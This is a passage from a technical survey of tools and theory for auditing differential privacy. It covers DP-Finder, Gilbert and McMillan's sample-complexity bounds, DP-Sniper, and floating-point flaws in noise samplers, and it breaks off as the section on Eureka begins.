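Shared noise helps most when the privacy loss is small. Two yes-or-no outcomes with different probabilities cannot be perfectly correlated, and 0.97 is about the highest correlation possible for probabilities of 3.24 and 3.04 per cent. Bichsel and colleagues report correlations as high as 0.999, which would cut the number of runs a thousandfold for two nearly equal probabilities. But a correlation that high is possible only if the log ratio is at most 0.002, so such a pair shows practically no privacy loss. In the noisy count, shared noise saves about 60 per cent of the runs for the correct version (ε = 0.5) but only 14 per cent for the broken version (ε = 2). Most of the algorithms in the DP-Finder experiments have a proven ε between 0.1 and 0.2, where the saving can still be large.

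### Smoothing the program

Once the noise values are fixed, each run is deterministic, and the estimated ratio depends only on the inputs and the event. Moving an input entry slightly usually changes no run from a hit to a miss, so the hit counts stay constant and then jump. The ratio therefore has no useful slope that a numerical optimizer could follow to improve the inputs step by step.

Bichsel and colleagues replace the program with a *differentiable surrogate*, a smooth function that stays close to the original. Their main example is a simplified relative of the sparse vector technique, which they call above-threshold. It adds Laplace noise of scale 20 to the threshold T and to each entry of the input, then reports for every entry whether it is above or below. Suppose the draws are 7.5 for the threshold and −23.3 for the first entry, x₁. The program then contains the line

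if x₁ − 23.3 ≥ T + 7.5, then y₁ = 1, else y₁ = 0,

which becomes

y₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (x₁ − 23.3 − T − 7.5))).

This S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, equals 0.5 when x₁ is 30.8 above T. It is 0.993 when x₁ is 0.1 higher and 0.007 when it is 0.1 lower. The number 50 controls the steepness, and a larger value would bring the curve closer to the original jump.

The other rules follow the same idea:

- "A and B" becomes the product A · B.
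- "A or B" becomes A + B − A · B.
- "Not A" becomes 1 − A.
- A test of whether y equals 0 becomes exp(−2500 · y²), which is 1 at zero and falls off steeply on both sides.
- A choice between two values becomes a weighted average of them, with the smoothed condition as the weight.

The event "below, below" on two entries thus becomes exp(−2500 · y₁²) · exp(−2500 · y₂²). Averaging this product over all the noise draws gives a smooth estimate of the event's probability on D. The same calculation for D′, with the same draws, estimates its probability on D′.

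Each search starts from a random pair of neighbouring inputs and a random event. For most of the algorithms tested, the event is a single output that stays fixed during the search. DP-Finder draws 2,000 sets of noise values and keeps doubling the number until the estimated confidence interval for the log ratio is narrower than 0.004. A standard optimizer, sequential least squares programming, then adjusts the inputs while keeping them neighbours. After 50 searches, DP-Finder keeps the pair and event with the highest estimate.

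In one DP-Finder example, the search starts from the inputs (7.4, 4.7) and (8.1, 4.6) with the event "below, below". It ends at (49.4, 49.4) and (50.4, 50.4), where both entries rise by 1, the full amount allowed, and the log ratio is 0.05. No pair could give a larger log ratio for this event, because raising the threshold by 1 offsets the change in both entries, and with noise of scale 20 that shift changes the log probability by at most 1/20, or 0.05.

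The optimizer can stop at a local peak or overfit to the particular noise values it uses. Overfitting would make an estimate from those same values too high, which is also why StatDP needs fresh runs for its final test. The exact calculation at the end removes this bias, and PSI completed it in every experiment. If PSI ran out of time on a larger program, DP-Finder could fall back on a new, larger sample with a guaranteed interval.

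### Results on nine algorithms

Bichsel and colleagues tested above-threshold, five published variants of the sparse vector technique, two versions of noisy max, and a noisy sum. The six threshold algorithms took an input with four entries, each of which could differ by up to 1 between neighbours.

DP-Finder's clearest success was on noisy max. The algorithm is provably 0.1-differentially private at the noise level tested, and DP-Finder found a counterexample to 0.099-differential privacy, so the true ε lies between 0.099 and 0.1. For the version with exponential noise, all 50 searches ended very close to the proved value of 0.1.

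For above-threshold, the proved ε was 0.45 and the search reached only 0.173. Bichsel and colleagues left open whether the proved bound was loose or the search had missed a larger violation. The proved value comes from the accounting for the sparse vector technique, which adds 0.05 for the threshold and 0.1 for each of up to four "above" reports. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Each of the four entries changes by at most 1 and has noise of scale 20, so releasing all four noisy entries would give an ε of at most 4/20, or 0.2. The reports depend only on these noisy entries and on a threshold whose noise is independent of the data, so their ε is also at most 0.2.

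The true value is also 0.2. Suppose two entries lie far below the threshold and two far above it, and consider the event that all four reports are wrong. Moving every entry 1 further from the threshold divides the event's probability by nearly e^0.2. The further out the entries start, the closer the log ratio of the two probabilities gets to 0.2, but the rarer the event becomes.

DP-Finder's settings exclude such rare events by limiting the optimizer to events with an estimated probability of at least 1 per cent, because rarer ones take more runs to estimate. With the four entries placed symmetrically, an event at this limit gives a log ratio of about 0.177, so the 0.173 that DP-Finder found is close to the maximum it could have reported. Allowing events with a probability of one in a thousand would have raised that maximum to about 0.19.

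Bichsel and colleagues measured the optimizer's contribution by comparing the 50 optimized results for each algorithm with 50 random choices of pair and event. The median log ratio was 2 to 33 times higher with optimization, with the smallest gain on Lee and Clifton's version of the sparse vector technique and the largest on the noisy sum. This comparison somewhat overstates the optimizer's advantage, because an auditor reports the best result, not the median, and could try many more random choices in the time one optimization takes. On Stoddard and colleagues' version, where the ratio can be infinite, random choice and optimization each produced one infinite result in 50.

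The number of noise draws ranged from roughly 10,000 to 10 million and varied widely even between searches on the same algorithm. For each algorithm, the average search took less than five minutes on a machine with 128 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The optimizer used most of that time.

### What the search requires

DP-Finder can estimate a ratio from outputs alone, but its full method needs much more than black-box access, although *SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić, 2026) lists it among the tools that need only that. Correlated sampling requires control over the program's random draws, and later work also used this kind of control to locate bugs. The noise distribution must not depend on the input, or the same draws would not suit both datasets. The smoothing rules need the source code and apply only to programs with simple branches and loops of known length. For other programs,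 DP-Finder falls back on random search.

The prototype did not automate the smoothing rules, so Bichsel and colleagues smoothed each program by hand. They also rewrote each algorithm in PSI's language for the final calculation. The exact ratio is therefore that of the PSI version, and it would not reflect a bug that exists only in the deployed software.

Wang and colleagues also ran DP-Finder on their nine faulty mechanisms. It found counterexamples for two of them unaided and for four more after the researchers set extra arguments by hand. StatDP had found counterexamples for these six in seconds, while DP-Finder took between 19 minutes and 3.2 hours for each. Sampling explains only a small part of the difference, because DP-Finder's 50 searches used about 20 million noise draws in total, several times as many runs as StatDP makes, but took hundreds of times as long.

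DP-Finder failed on the other three, including the sparse vector mechanism whose claimed ε is only 0.1 too low. A search for the largest ε should be better at detecting such a small gap than a fixed list of inputs. The 1 per cent limit may be one reason DP-Finder failed, since it can hide the last tenth of the privacy loss, as it did for above-threshold.

*SuperDP* also searches for the worst case, but without sampling. Chatterjee and colleagues look for a pair of inputs and a non-negative function of the output whose average is more than e^ε times as large on one input as on the other. Such a function exists exactly when the pair violates the claim, and their tool derives guaranteed bounds on both averages from the program's code. It refuted privacy claims for 13 of 15 test programs, including one whose violation occurs less than once in a million runs. It timed out on noisy max and the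 sparse vector technique because it had difficulty with branches that compare a noisy value with another variable. DP-Finder avoids that difficulty by fixing the noise before it smooths the comparison.

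## Gilbert and McMillan: how many samples verification needs

StatDP and DP-Finder search for privacy violations, but they provide no assurance that a mechanism is private when they find none. A customer or regulator deciding whether to trust a mechanism needs that assurance. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) worked out how many outputs a test needs to provide it. No finite number is enough for pure differential privacy, and although a finite number is enough for approximate differential privacy, it becomes enormous at the values of δ that practitioners regard as safe.

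### What a property tester must do

*Property testing* is a branch of computer science that studies how to tell, from a limited number of observations, whether an object has a property or is far from having it. Gilbert and McMillan require two things of a tester for privacy:

- If the mechanism satisfies the claimed guarantee, the tester accepts it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the mechanism misses the guarantee by more than a tolerance α, the tester rejects it with probability at least 2/3.

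For pure privacy, the tolerance applies to ε. With a claim of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the tester must reject every mechanism whose true ε is above 0.6. For approximate privacy, ε stays fixed and the tolerance applies to δ. A mechanism that misses the claim by less than the tolerance may pass or fail. Without the tolerance, no fixed number of runs would be enough, because the number needed to distinguish a true ε of 0.5 from a slightly higher one grows without limit as the two get closer.

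The 2/3 probability is a convention, and a majority vote over about 45 repetitions raises it to 99 per cent. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the tester has to catch every mechanism beyond the tolerance, including ones nobody has thought of.

Dixit, Jha and Thakurta (2012), in *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution*, were the first to treat privacy as a property to test. A mechanism M with finitely many outputs satisfies pure differential privacy exactly when, for every output z, changing one record in the dataset D changes ln Pr[M(D) = z] by at most ε. A function whose changes are limited in this way is called *Lipschitz*, and fast testers for Lipschitz functions already existed. The privacy tester runs one of them for each possible output. Checking every dataset would take too much computation, so a pass means only that the guarantee very probably holds outside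 a set of datasets that seldom occur.

In 2013, Dixit, Jha and colleagues published *Testing the Lipschitz Property over Product Distributions with Applications to Data Privacy*, whose method needs an oracle that returns the exact probability of any output on any dataset. They conceded that it was not clear how to build such an oracle efficiently. The oracle removes the main difficulty of verification, since it can return a probability of 10^−9 as easily as one of 0.5. Gilbert and McMillan gave the tester only outputs to count, so it needs many samples to assess rare ones.

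### Verifying is as hard as breaking

Gilbert and McMillan's first result relates the tester's work to an attacker's. Suppose a tester needs r outputs from each of two neighbouring datasets. The privacy guarantee covers every neighbouring pair, so any mechanism that misses it by more than the tolerance must do so on at least one pair, D and D′.

An attacker receives r outputs, either all from D or all from D′, and wants to know which. Knowing how the mechanism works, the attacker generates r more outputs from D and gives both batches to the tester as if they came from the two datasets of an unknown mechanism. If the received outputs came from D, the batches have the same distribution. A mechanism that treats two datasets identically is perfectly private, so the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the received outputs came from D′, the tester has samples from the faulty mechanism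 on the pair of datasets that reveals its privacy violation, so it rejects with probability at least 2/3. The attacker can therefore use the verdict to identify the dataset from r received outputs with probability at least 2/3.

The argument also gives a lower bound on the number of samples a tester needs. Consider a mechanism that always outputs 0 on D′, but on D outputs 1 with probability one in a million. This mechanism violates pure privacy for every ε, so a tester for pure privacy has to reject it. The tester therefore needs at least as many samples as an attacker needs to identify the dataset with probability 2/3, whether it is D or D′, which is about 690,000.

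Gilbert and McMillan conclude that "verifiability and privacy are directly at odds". If a guarantee can be verified with few samples, every mechanism that clearly fails it can also be broken with few samples, and they infer that such a guarantee cannot be strong. However, the theorem covers only mechanisms that fail by more than the tolerance, so it does not show that accepted mechanisms can be broken.

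Liu and Oh (2019), in *Minimax Rates of Estimating Approximate Differential Privacy*, conclude from the same work that nobody should test a mechanism on sensitive data, because accurate testing uses up the privacy of the datasets involved. Auditors can usually follow this rule without any loss by testing on made-up data, such as StatDP's lists of zeros, ones and twos.

### Why no number of runs verifies pure privacy

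The impossibility proof compares a sound mechanism with a faulty one. Both have only two possible outputs, one rare and one common, and the prover may choose the number A freely.

| Mechanism | Probability of the rare output on D | Probability of the rare output on D′ | True ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | e^−(A+ε) | e^−A | ε |
| Faulty | e^−(A+ε) | e^−2A | A − ε |

The true ε is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in each row. With a claimed ε of 0.1 and A = 20, the faulty mechanism's true ε is 19.9. A tester has to accept the sound mechanism and reject the faulty one.

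Outputs from D don't help distinguish the two mechanisms, because they behave identically there. On D′ the rare output has a probability of about 2 × 10^−9 under the sound mechanism and 4 × 10^−18 under the faulty one. The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how much evidence one run on D′ provides. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two mechanisms. The logarithm is A for the rare output, which occurs with probability e^−A under the sound mechanism, and close to zero for the common output, which is almost equally likely under both. A run of the sound mechanism therefore provides only about A·e^−A of evidence on average.

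Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a limit on any test. With r runs on D′, the probability of acceptance can differ between the two mechanisms by at most

√(r · A · e^−A / 2).

The tester must accept the sound mechanism with probability at least 2/3 and the faulty one with probability at most 1/3, so the difference has to be at least 1/3. Solving for r gives

r ≥ (2/9) · e^A / A.

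Ignoring the constant, e^A/A is about 2.4 × 10^7 at A = 20. At A = 40 it is 5.9 × 10^15, and that many runs would take almost 190 years at a million per second. Since A has no upper limit, any fixed number of runs is too small for some A, so no tester with a finite number of runs exists.

A simpler argument gives an even higher figure. The two mechanisms can produce different results only if the rare output appears on D′, and the chance of that in r runs is at most r·e^−A. That chance must be at least 1/3, so r must be at least e^A/3, which is 1.6 × 10^8 at A = 20.

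Deciding during sampling whether to continue does not remove this limit. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that a procedure for estimating ε that is certain to stop eventually cannot guarantee even modest accuracy and confidence for every mechanism.

The argument starts with a harmless mechanism, on which the procedure will almost always stop within some number of runs N. It then adds an output that occurs far less often than once in N runs but is vastly more likely on one dataset than on the other. This output will almost never appear in the procedure's runs, so the procedure will almost always give the same answer as before, even though the true ε can be arbitrarily large. Gorla and colleagues work mainly with local differential privacy, in which people randomize their own data before sending it,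 but the result carries over to mechanisms that process a whole dataset.

### The cost for approximate privacy

The faulty mechanism still satisfies approximate differential privacy with a small δ. At A = 20, its rare output has a probability of 1.9 × 10^−9 on D, so ε = 0.1 and δ = 2 × 10^−9 suffice. More generally, if altering a mechanism changes no event's probability by more than α on either dataset, its pure ε can become infinite, but the δ required at a fixed ε rises by at most (1 + e^ε)·α. A good estimate of the output probabilities is therefore enough to estimate δ.

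Gilbert and McMillan use this in a simple tester for mechanisms with n possible outputs. Write pᵢ and qᵢ for the probabilities of output i on D and D′. The smallest δ that satisfies the inequality in this direction is

Σ max(0, pᵢ − e^ε·qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all n outputs. The worst event consists of exactly those outputs for which pᵢ is greater than e^ε·qᵢ, so this tester has no need to search for an event. It runs the mechanism about r times on each dataset, puts the observed frequencies into the formula, and accepts if the sum is below δ + α.

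Suppose the noisy count with a claimed ε of 0.5 reports only whether its output is below 1. The correct version reports "below" with probability 0.5 on one dataset and 0.303 on the other, and 0.5 − 1.65 × 0.303 is zero. For the broken version, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.068, and the same calculation gives 0.39. The report "not below" adds nothing in either case.

With estimated frequencies, the sum tends to come out too high. An output exactly at the limit should contribute zero, but chance pushes its difference above zero about half the time and below zero the other half, and the formula keeps only the positive values. Over n outputs this excess averages at most √(n(1 + e^2ε)/r). Setting

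r = 4n(1 + e^2ε)/α²

reduces it to α/2 and leaves the other half of α for random variation. (With only one or two outputs, the formula needs 12 in place of 4n.) The tester then rejects mechanisms whose δ exceeds the claim by more than 2α. For ε = 0.1, the runs needed on each dataset are:

| α | 10 possible outputs | 1,024 possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 9 × 10^7 | 9 × 10^9 |
| 10^−8 | 9 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^19 |

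A list of ten "above" or "below" reports from the sparse vector technique can take up to 1,024 values, so the second column is realistic. At a million runs per second, the smallest number of runs in the table, which is for ten outputs, would take a minute and a half. With ten outputs and α = 10^−8, the test would take 28,000 years.

Gilbert and McMillan regard a δ of about 10^−8 as typical, and verifying it requires a tolerance α of similar size. With α = 10^−3, a mechanism that publishes a person's full record once in a thousand runs could pass as having δ = 10^−8. With a million runs on each dataset, an auditor can verify δ only to within about 0.02, even for a mechanism with ten outputs.

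No tester could do much better. Gilbert and McMillan prove that, for small ε, every tester needs at least on the order of 1/α² runs and nearly n runs. The first bound is the usual number of flips needed to detect a change of α in a coin's bias. The second relies on Paul Valiant's theorem that, for properties of this kind, outputs too rare to recur in the sample are of almost no use to any tester. The simple tester matches the first bound in α when n is fixed and the second in n when α is fixed, but the number of runs it needs grows with the product of the two.

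Liu and Oh settled how the two combine. The typical squared error of the simple estimate is of order e^ε·n/r, a factor of e^ε smaller than the earlier analysis had suggested. When n is large and comparable to r, the best possible method lowers the error only to e^ε·n/(r·ln r). Their estimator achieves this by replacing max(0, p − e^ε·q) with a smooth polynomial near its kink, which removes much of the upward bias. With 100,000 runs the logarithm is 11.5, so the method is as accurate as the simple estimate with more than a million runs. For a mechanism with ten outputs and a huge number of runs, the method gives no such saving, and the number of runs needed still grows as 1/α².

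All these numbers are for one pair of datasets. Testing every pair is infeasible when there are too many possible datasets to list, and Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues prove in *Eureka* that no efficient black-box estimator exists if the inputs are unrestricted. Gilbert and McMillan consider a weaker guarantee that may fail for a fraction γ of randomly drawn pairs. To test it, they run the two-dataset tester on many random pairs, which multiplies the number of runs by roughly ln(1/γ)/γ. With ten outputs, ε = 0.1, α = 10^−3 and γ = 0.01, the total is about 4 × 10^10 runs, or 11 hours at a million runs per second. The test also requires knowing the distribution from which real datasets come. The guarantee is weakest for people with unusual records, who seldom appear in a random draw and may be harmed most by a loss of privacy.

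### What a description of the mechanism buys

An owner who will not release source code may be willing to publish the mechanism's exact output probabilities for every dataset. The tester need not trust this description. It first calculates whether the described mechanism would satisfy the privacy claim, and rejects if not. It then checks whether the real outputs fit the description. If they fit to within α, the real δ exceeds the described δ by at most (1 + e^ε)·α.

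For approximate privacy, this reduces the number of runs needed from order n/α² to order √n/α², because checking a known distribution is easier than estimating an unknown one. Suppose the description lists a million equally likely outputs. Among 5,000 runs, about 12 pairs should give the same output by coincidence. If the real mechanism uses only half of those outputs, there will be about 25 such pairs. The tester can detect the difference after seeing at most 0.5 per cent of the possible outputs. But the number of runs still grows as 1/α², so at α = 10^−8 even a mechanism with ten outputs would need on the order of 10^16 runs.

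Verifying pure privacy is impossible without a description of the mechanism, but possible with one if m, the smallest probability of any output on any dataset, is not too small. Suppose the description lists two outputs, each with probability 1/2 on every dataset. If the tester confirms these probabilities to within 0.01, no rare output can have a huge ratio between datasets. The largest possible ratio is 0.51/0.49, so the true ε is at most about 0.04.

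Gilbert and McMillan give a tester that detects a true ε more than 10α too high, using on the order of ln n/(α²m²) runs. They also prove that every tester needs at least on the order of 1/(α²m) runs, which leaves some room for improvement. For ten equally likely outputs and α = 0.01, their tester needs about 2 × 10^6 runs, ignoring constants. If one of the ten outputs has a probability of only 10^−6, it needs about 2 × 10^16. A mechanism that adds Laplace noise and rounds the result to a whole number has arbitrarily rare outputs, so m is zero and the description does not help test pure privacy.

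A description that gives only the average output on each dataset does not help verify pure differential privacy, because an owner can add a rare, revealing output that barely changes the average.

Gorla and colleagues replace the full description with the assumption that outputs lie in a bounded interval and that their density changes gradually. On an interval of length 1, if the density's slope never exceeds C and C is below 2, the density is at least 1 − C/2 everywhere, which again rules out rare outputs. A simple histogram can then estimate ε for a pair to any desired accuracy. The condition is fairly strict. Laplace noise confined to the interval from 0 to 1 meets it at scale 1 (ε = 1) but not at scale 0.8 (ε = 1.25). In their experiments on confined Laplace noise, about 1/400 of the number of samples given by the theory was enough.

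An owner can lie about smoothness as well as about ε. If the histogram contradicts the claimed ε, at least one of the two claims is false, but even if it agrees, the owner may still have hidden a violation in a narrow spike. Gorla and colleagues therefore add a check that compares neighbouring bars of the histogram, which catches large lies about smoothness but not small ones.

### Why StatDP still finds bugs in seconds

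StatDP could refute several published algorithms in seconds per test despite these bounds because its task is much easier. A property tester has to reject every mechanism beyond the tolerance, so the number of samples it needs depends on the mechanism that is hardest to reject. StatDP only searches for a counterexample for the algorithm it is testing, and the number of samples this takes depends on how often that algorithm's bug shows in the output.

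In the noisy max version that releases the highest value, the violation occurs so often that about 2,000 runs on each dataset are usually enough to refute the claimed ε of 1.5. Gilbert and McMillan make the same distinction, calling Ding and colleagues' results promising when violations are frequent and the owner is not an adversary.

Even Gilbert and McMillan's own tester needs few runs when the violation is large. The broken noisy count that reports only "below" or "not below" exceeds its claim by a δ of 0.39, so α can be as high as 0.19, and about 1,200 runs on each dataset satisfy the formula. But a pass at that tolerance would be almost worthless, because it would not rule out a δ of 0.38.

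Liu and Oh tested their estimator on StatDP's input patterns with about 100,000 samples on an ordinary laptop. For the histogram with the inverted noise scale and a claimed ε of 0.5, the estimated δ was well above zero at that ε and indicated the correct value of 2. For Lee and Clifton's sparse vector variant, also with a claimed ε of 0.5, the estimated δ reached zero between ε = 0.8 and 0.9, and the exact value is 0.875.

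Honest mistakes can also show up rarely, as with the seldom-used faulty branch in the sparse vector variant that StatDP missed. A dishonest developer can make a leak as rare as necessary to evade an audit. If an auditor plans r runs, a mechanism that publishes a full record with probability 1/(100r) per run will pass about 99 audits in 100. For a million runs, that probability is 10^−8. Such a leak violates any claim of pure privacy, but a claim with δ = 10^−8 permits it.

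## DP-Sniper: letting a classifier choose the event

When a bug often shows in a mechanism's output, the auditor's main difficulty is finding an event that reveals it. StatDP tries a fixed list of events, and DP-Finder needs the source code to search for better ones. DP-Sniper (Bichsel, Steffen, Bogunovic and Vechev, 2021) needs only the mechanism's outputs. It trains a classifier to predict which of two datasets produced an output, then builds an event from the outputs that point most strongly to one of them. To use the public code, eth-sri's *DP-Sniper*, a user only has to supply a function that runs the mechanism.

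### From a classifier to an event

For a given pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, DP-Sniper works in four steps:

1. It runs the mechanism many times on both datasets and trains a classifier on the labelled outputs. For any output, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the output came from D.
2. It ranks outputs from D′ by score and sets a threshold so that a share c of them lie above it. With c = 0.01 and 100,000 outputs, these are the 1,000 highest scores. The event is "score above the threshold".
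3. Many outputs may have exactly the threshold score, so that including them all makes the event too large and excluding them all makes it too small. DP-Sniper then tosses a biased coin for each one, which brings the event's total probability on D′ to c.
4. It runs the mechanism afresh on both datasets, counts how often the event occurs, and computes a lower bound on ε from confidence limits such as Clopper–Pearson.

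The coin tosses do not make the test unfair. They do not depend on the dataset, so they cannot add any privacy loss.

DP-Sniper still needs someone to propose the pairs of inputs. It uses the same hand-picked patterns as StatDP, so both tools can miss a fault that appears only on other inputs.

### Why the ranking gives the best event

Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities, or densities, of output z on D and D′. The auditor wants the event with the highest probability on D among all events with probability c on D′, because it gives the largest ratio between the two probabilities. According to the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a standard result about statistical tests, this event consists of the outputs with the largest values of p(z)/q(z).

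The proof compares this event, E\*, with any other event E of the same size. Suppose p(z)/q(z) is at least t for every output in E\* and at most t for every output outside it. Because both events have size c, the outputs only in E\* have the same total probability on D′ as those only in E, which we call m. On D, the outputs only in E\* have a total probability of at least t·m, and those only in E have at most t·m. Replacing E\* with E therefore cannot raise the probability on D. If several outputs have a ratio of exactly t, the coin tosses select the right share of them.

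A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of outputs from both datasets, gives output z the score

p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)) = r / (1 + r), where r = p(z)/q(z).

This score rises with r, so ranking outputs by score is the same as ranking them by ratio.

In the broken noisy count, every output below 1 has the same ratio, e² or about 7.4, and no other output has a higher ratio. On D′ these outputs have a total probability of 0.068, which is more than DP-Sniper's target of 0.01. DP-Sniper therefore uses the coin to keep about 15 per cent of them, which gives the event a probability of 0.01 on D′ and 0.074 on D. The logarithm of the ratio is 2, the true ε.

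A real classifier only has to rank the outputs correctly. *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that DP-Sniper uses logistic regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers, and objects to relying on such parametric models. When the output is a single number, the logistic regression score can only steadily rise or steadily fall as that number increases. In the noisy count, it would choose roughly "output below 0.04", which also has probabilities of 0.074 and 0.01, so this restriction doesn't weaken the bound. But it would miss the most revealing outputs if they lay in the middle of the range. A poor classifier weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the final counts come from fresh runs.

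### The choice of c

If c is too large, the event has to include outputs that reveal little. With c = 0.5, the best event for the broken noisy count is "output below 2". Its probabilities are 0.932 and 0.5, so the logarithm of their ratio drops from 2 to 0.62.

If c is too small, the event occurs too rarely to measure well. With c = 0.01, the event occurs about 74 times in 1,000 runs on D and 10 times in 1,000 runs on D′, and the Clopper–Pearson limits give a lower bound of only about 1.2. The event "output below 1" gave a bound of 1.7 from the same number of runs, so 0.01 is smaller than necessary for this mechanism.

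The value of c also limits what an audit can find. No event has a probability above 1 on D, so with c = 0.01 the bound can never exceed ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, however many runs the auditor makes. Rare violations produce very small bounds. For example, Ding and colleagues describe a mechanism that always outputs 0 on D′ but outputs 1 on D about once in 8,100 runs, so its ε is infinite. DP-Sniper would have to include some of the 0 outputs in its event to reach a probability of 0.01 on D′. The event's probability on D would then be about 0.0101, for a log ratio of 0.012. Lowering c to 0.001 raises the limit to 6.9, but the auditor then needs ten times as many runs to get the same number of hits on D′.

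A small sample can limit the bound even more than c does. If an auditor tests 30 outputs from each side and separates them perfectly, the 95 per cent confidence limits give a lower bound on ε of only 2.0. DP-Sniper also has to use some of the data for training.

*Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without a minimum event size and fresh test data. This study of privacy tests for face images converted classifiers' observed error rates directly into values of ε, using the best threshold for each classifier. The result was often infinite even when the two distributions were identical. An extreme enough threshold will, by chance, include a few outputs from one distribution and none from the other, so the ratio has a zero denominator.

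When they reserved data for testing, they had the opposite problem. The classifier made no mistakes on the test images for 11 of 20 pairs of people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. But the lower bound on ε was still zero, because there were only 9 or 10 test images per person and the confidence limits had to cover 40 pairs at once. With 30 test images per person and no mistakes, the bound would have been 1.28 under the same correction.

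### Comparisons with earlier tools

In the talk *DP-Sniper*, Bichsel (2022) reported "up to 12.4 times stronger guarantees" than the best earlier tools gave, and a search 15.5 times faster. A stronger guarantee here means a higher lower bound on ε.

In a revised version of *Verifying Pufferfish Privacy in Hidden Markov Models* (2020), Liu, Wang and Zhang independently compared DP-Sniper and StatDP on a discrete version of noisy max with five counts, each 0, 1 or 2. The noise leaves a count of 0 or 2 unchanged with probability 2/3 and changes it to each of the other two values with probability 1/6. A count of 1 becomes 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The mechanism reports the position of the largest noisy count and breaks ties at random.

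The worst pair of inputs is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, with the event "position 1". The event has probability 0.2 on the first input, where all positions are equally likely, and 0.0507 on the second. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.372, which matches the exact value that Liu and colleagues computed.

| Tool | Runs or samples | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatDP, first execution | 500,000 in the final test | No violation found at 1.344 | About 600 |
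| StatDP, second execution | 500,000 in the final test | Violation found at 1.353 | About 600 |
| DP-Sniper, three executions | 10 million | 1.371 each time | About 4,600 |
| DP-Sniper, smaller sample | 1 million | 1.350 | 308 |

Liu and colleagues took StatDP's first result to mean that the mechanism satisfies 1.344-differential privacy, and called the tool unstable because the mechanism does not. But a high p-value never justifies concluding that a mechanism is differentially private. With 500,000 runs, StatDP's result varies by about 0.01 between executions by chance alone, which is roughly the difference they saw. DP-Sniper's answer was steadier partly because it used far more samples.

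DP-Sniper was also much slower than StatDP here, the reverse of what Bichsel reported. For Laplace noise, a fast library routine can draw all the random values at once. In the discrete mechanism, the noise distribution depends on the input, and DP-Sniper had to draw the values separately. DP-Sniper's speed advantage therefore depends on how easily the auditor can run the mechanism many times at once.

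### Noise on a finite computer

DP-Sniper also found a fault in an implementation rather than the algorithm itself. Bichsel reported that an implementation of the Laplace mechanism with a claimed ε of 0.1 did not satisfy even ε = 0.25. The Laplace mechanism is provably private when its noise can take any real value, but computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of binary digits.

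The usual way to generate Laplace noise is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1, take its logarithm, multiply by the noise scale, and choose the sign at random. Desfontaines and Haney (2023), in *How to break, then fix, differential privacy on finite computers*, point out that the usual random-number function does not produce every floating-point number between 0 and 1, so there are gaps in the values the noise can take.

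A sampler with only eight values of u, from 1/8 to 8/8, illustrates the problem. At scale 1, the noise can only be 0, ±0.134, ±0.288, ±0.470, ±0.693, ±0.981, ±1.386 or ±2.079. These are the possible outputs when the true count is 0, and adding 1 to each gives the possible outputs when it is 1. The two lists have no number in common, so an output of 0.134 proves that the true count is 0 rather than 1.

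Real samplers have far more values of u, and rounding makes the two lists overlap, but many outputs are still possible for only one of the counts. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, called the resulting distribution "porous" and showed that an attacker could exploit it with a few queries. All four general-purpose systems that were publicly available at the time were vulnerable.

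Some outputs are impossible on one of the datasets, so the true ε of such an implementation is infinite. DP-Sniper's bound of 0.25 refutes the claim of 0.1 but greatly understates the fault. Any single floating-point number is far too rare to be a useful event by itself, so the classifier has to find a pattern in the last digits that many outputs share.

Replacing the sampler may not solve the problem, because adding the noise to the true answer also involves rounding. Tumult Labs' *Tiny bits matter* describes *precision-based attacks*, which exploit the fact that floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero. Suppose the sampler can produce every standard 64-bit floating-point number. If the true count is 1, every output is a multiple of 2^−53, because adding the noise to 1 rounds away any finer digits. If the true count is 0, the output is the noise itself, which can have finer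 digits when it is small.

At a claimed ε of 0.1, about 3 per cent of the outputs for a count of 0 have such digits. An auditor who checked for them could refute the claim with about a thousand runs on each dataset. The size of the numbers alone would look like correct Laplace noise. Desfontaines and Haney report that these attacks work against several open-source libraries and outline a technique to block all attacks based on floating-point behaviour.

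Other researchers found related faults:

- Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended Mironov's attack to Gaussian noise, including the noise used to train private deep-learning models. They also studied attacks based on how long the program takes, which an audit of outputs alone would miss.
- Holohan and Braghin (2021), in *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy*, proposed a new way to draw the noise, so that an attacker cannot run the sampling calculation backwards to recover the true answer.
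- Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, showed that rounding can let one record change a computed sum by more than the ideal sensitivity. A library that uses the ideal value then adds too little noise.

Whole-number noise avoids these rounding problems, but a careless conversion can create new problems. Liu and colleagues tested a version of the sparse vector technique in which the threshold and the answers, with or without noise, are always 0, 1 or 2. The usual proof compares each noisy threshold with one that is 1 higher, but a threshold of 2 can't go higher. If the answers before the last one are all 1 on D and all 2 on D′, each "below" report roughly doubles the ratio of the probabilities. After four such reports followed by one "above", the ratio is about 32. It would be at most 16 if the original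 proof applied, and it grows without limit as the list of queries gets longer.

### Eureka: from a classifier's error rate to δ

DP-Sniper gives a lower bound on ε for pure differential privacy. In *Eureka*, Lu and colleagues use a classifier to estimate δ for any chosen ε. They train it on outputs from a special game instead of on equal numbers of plain outputs from D and D′.

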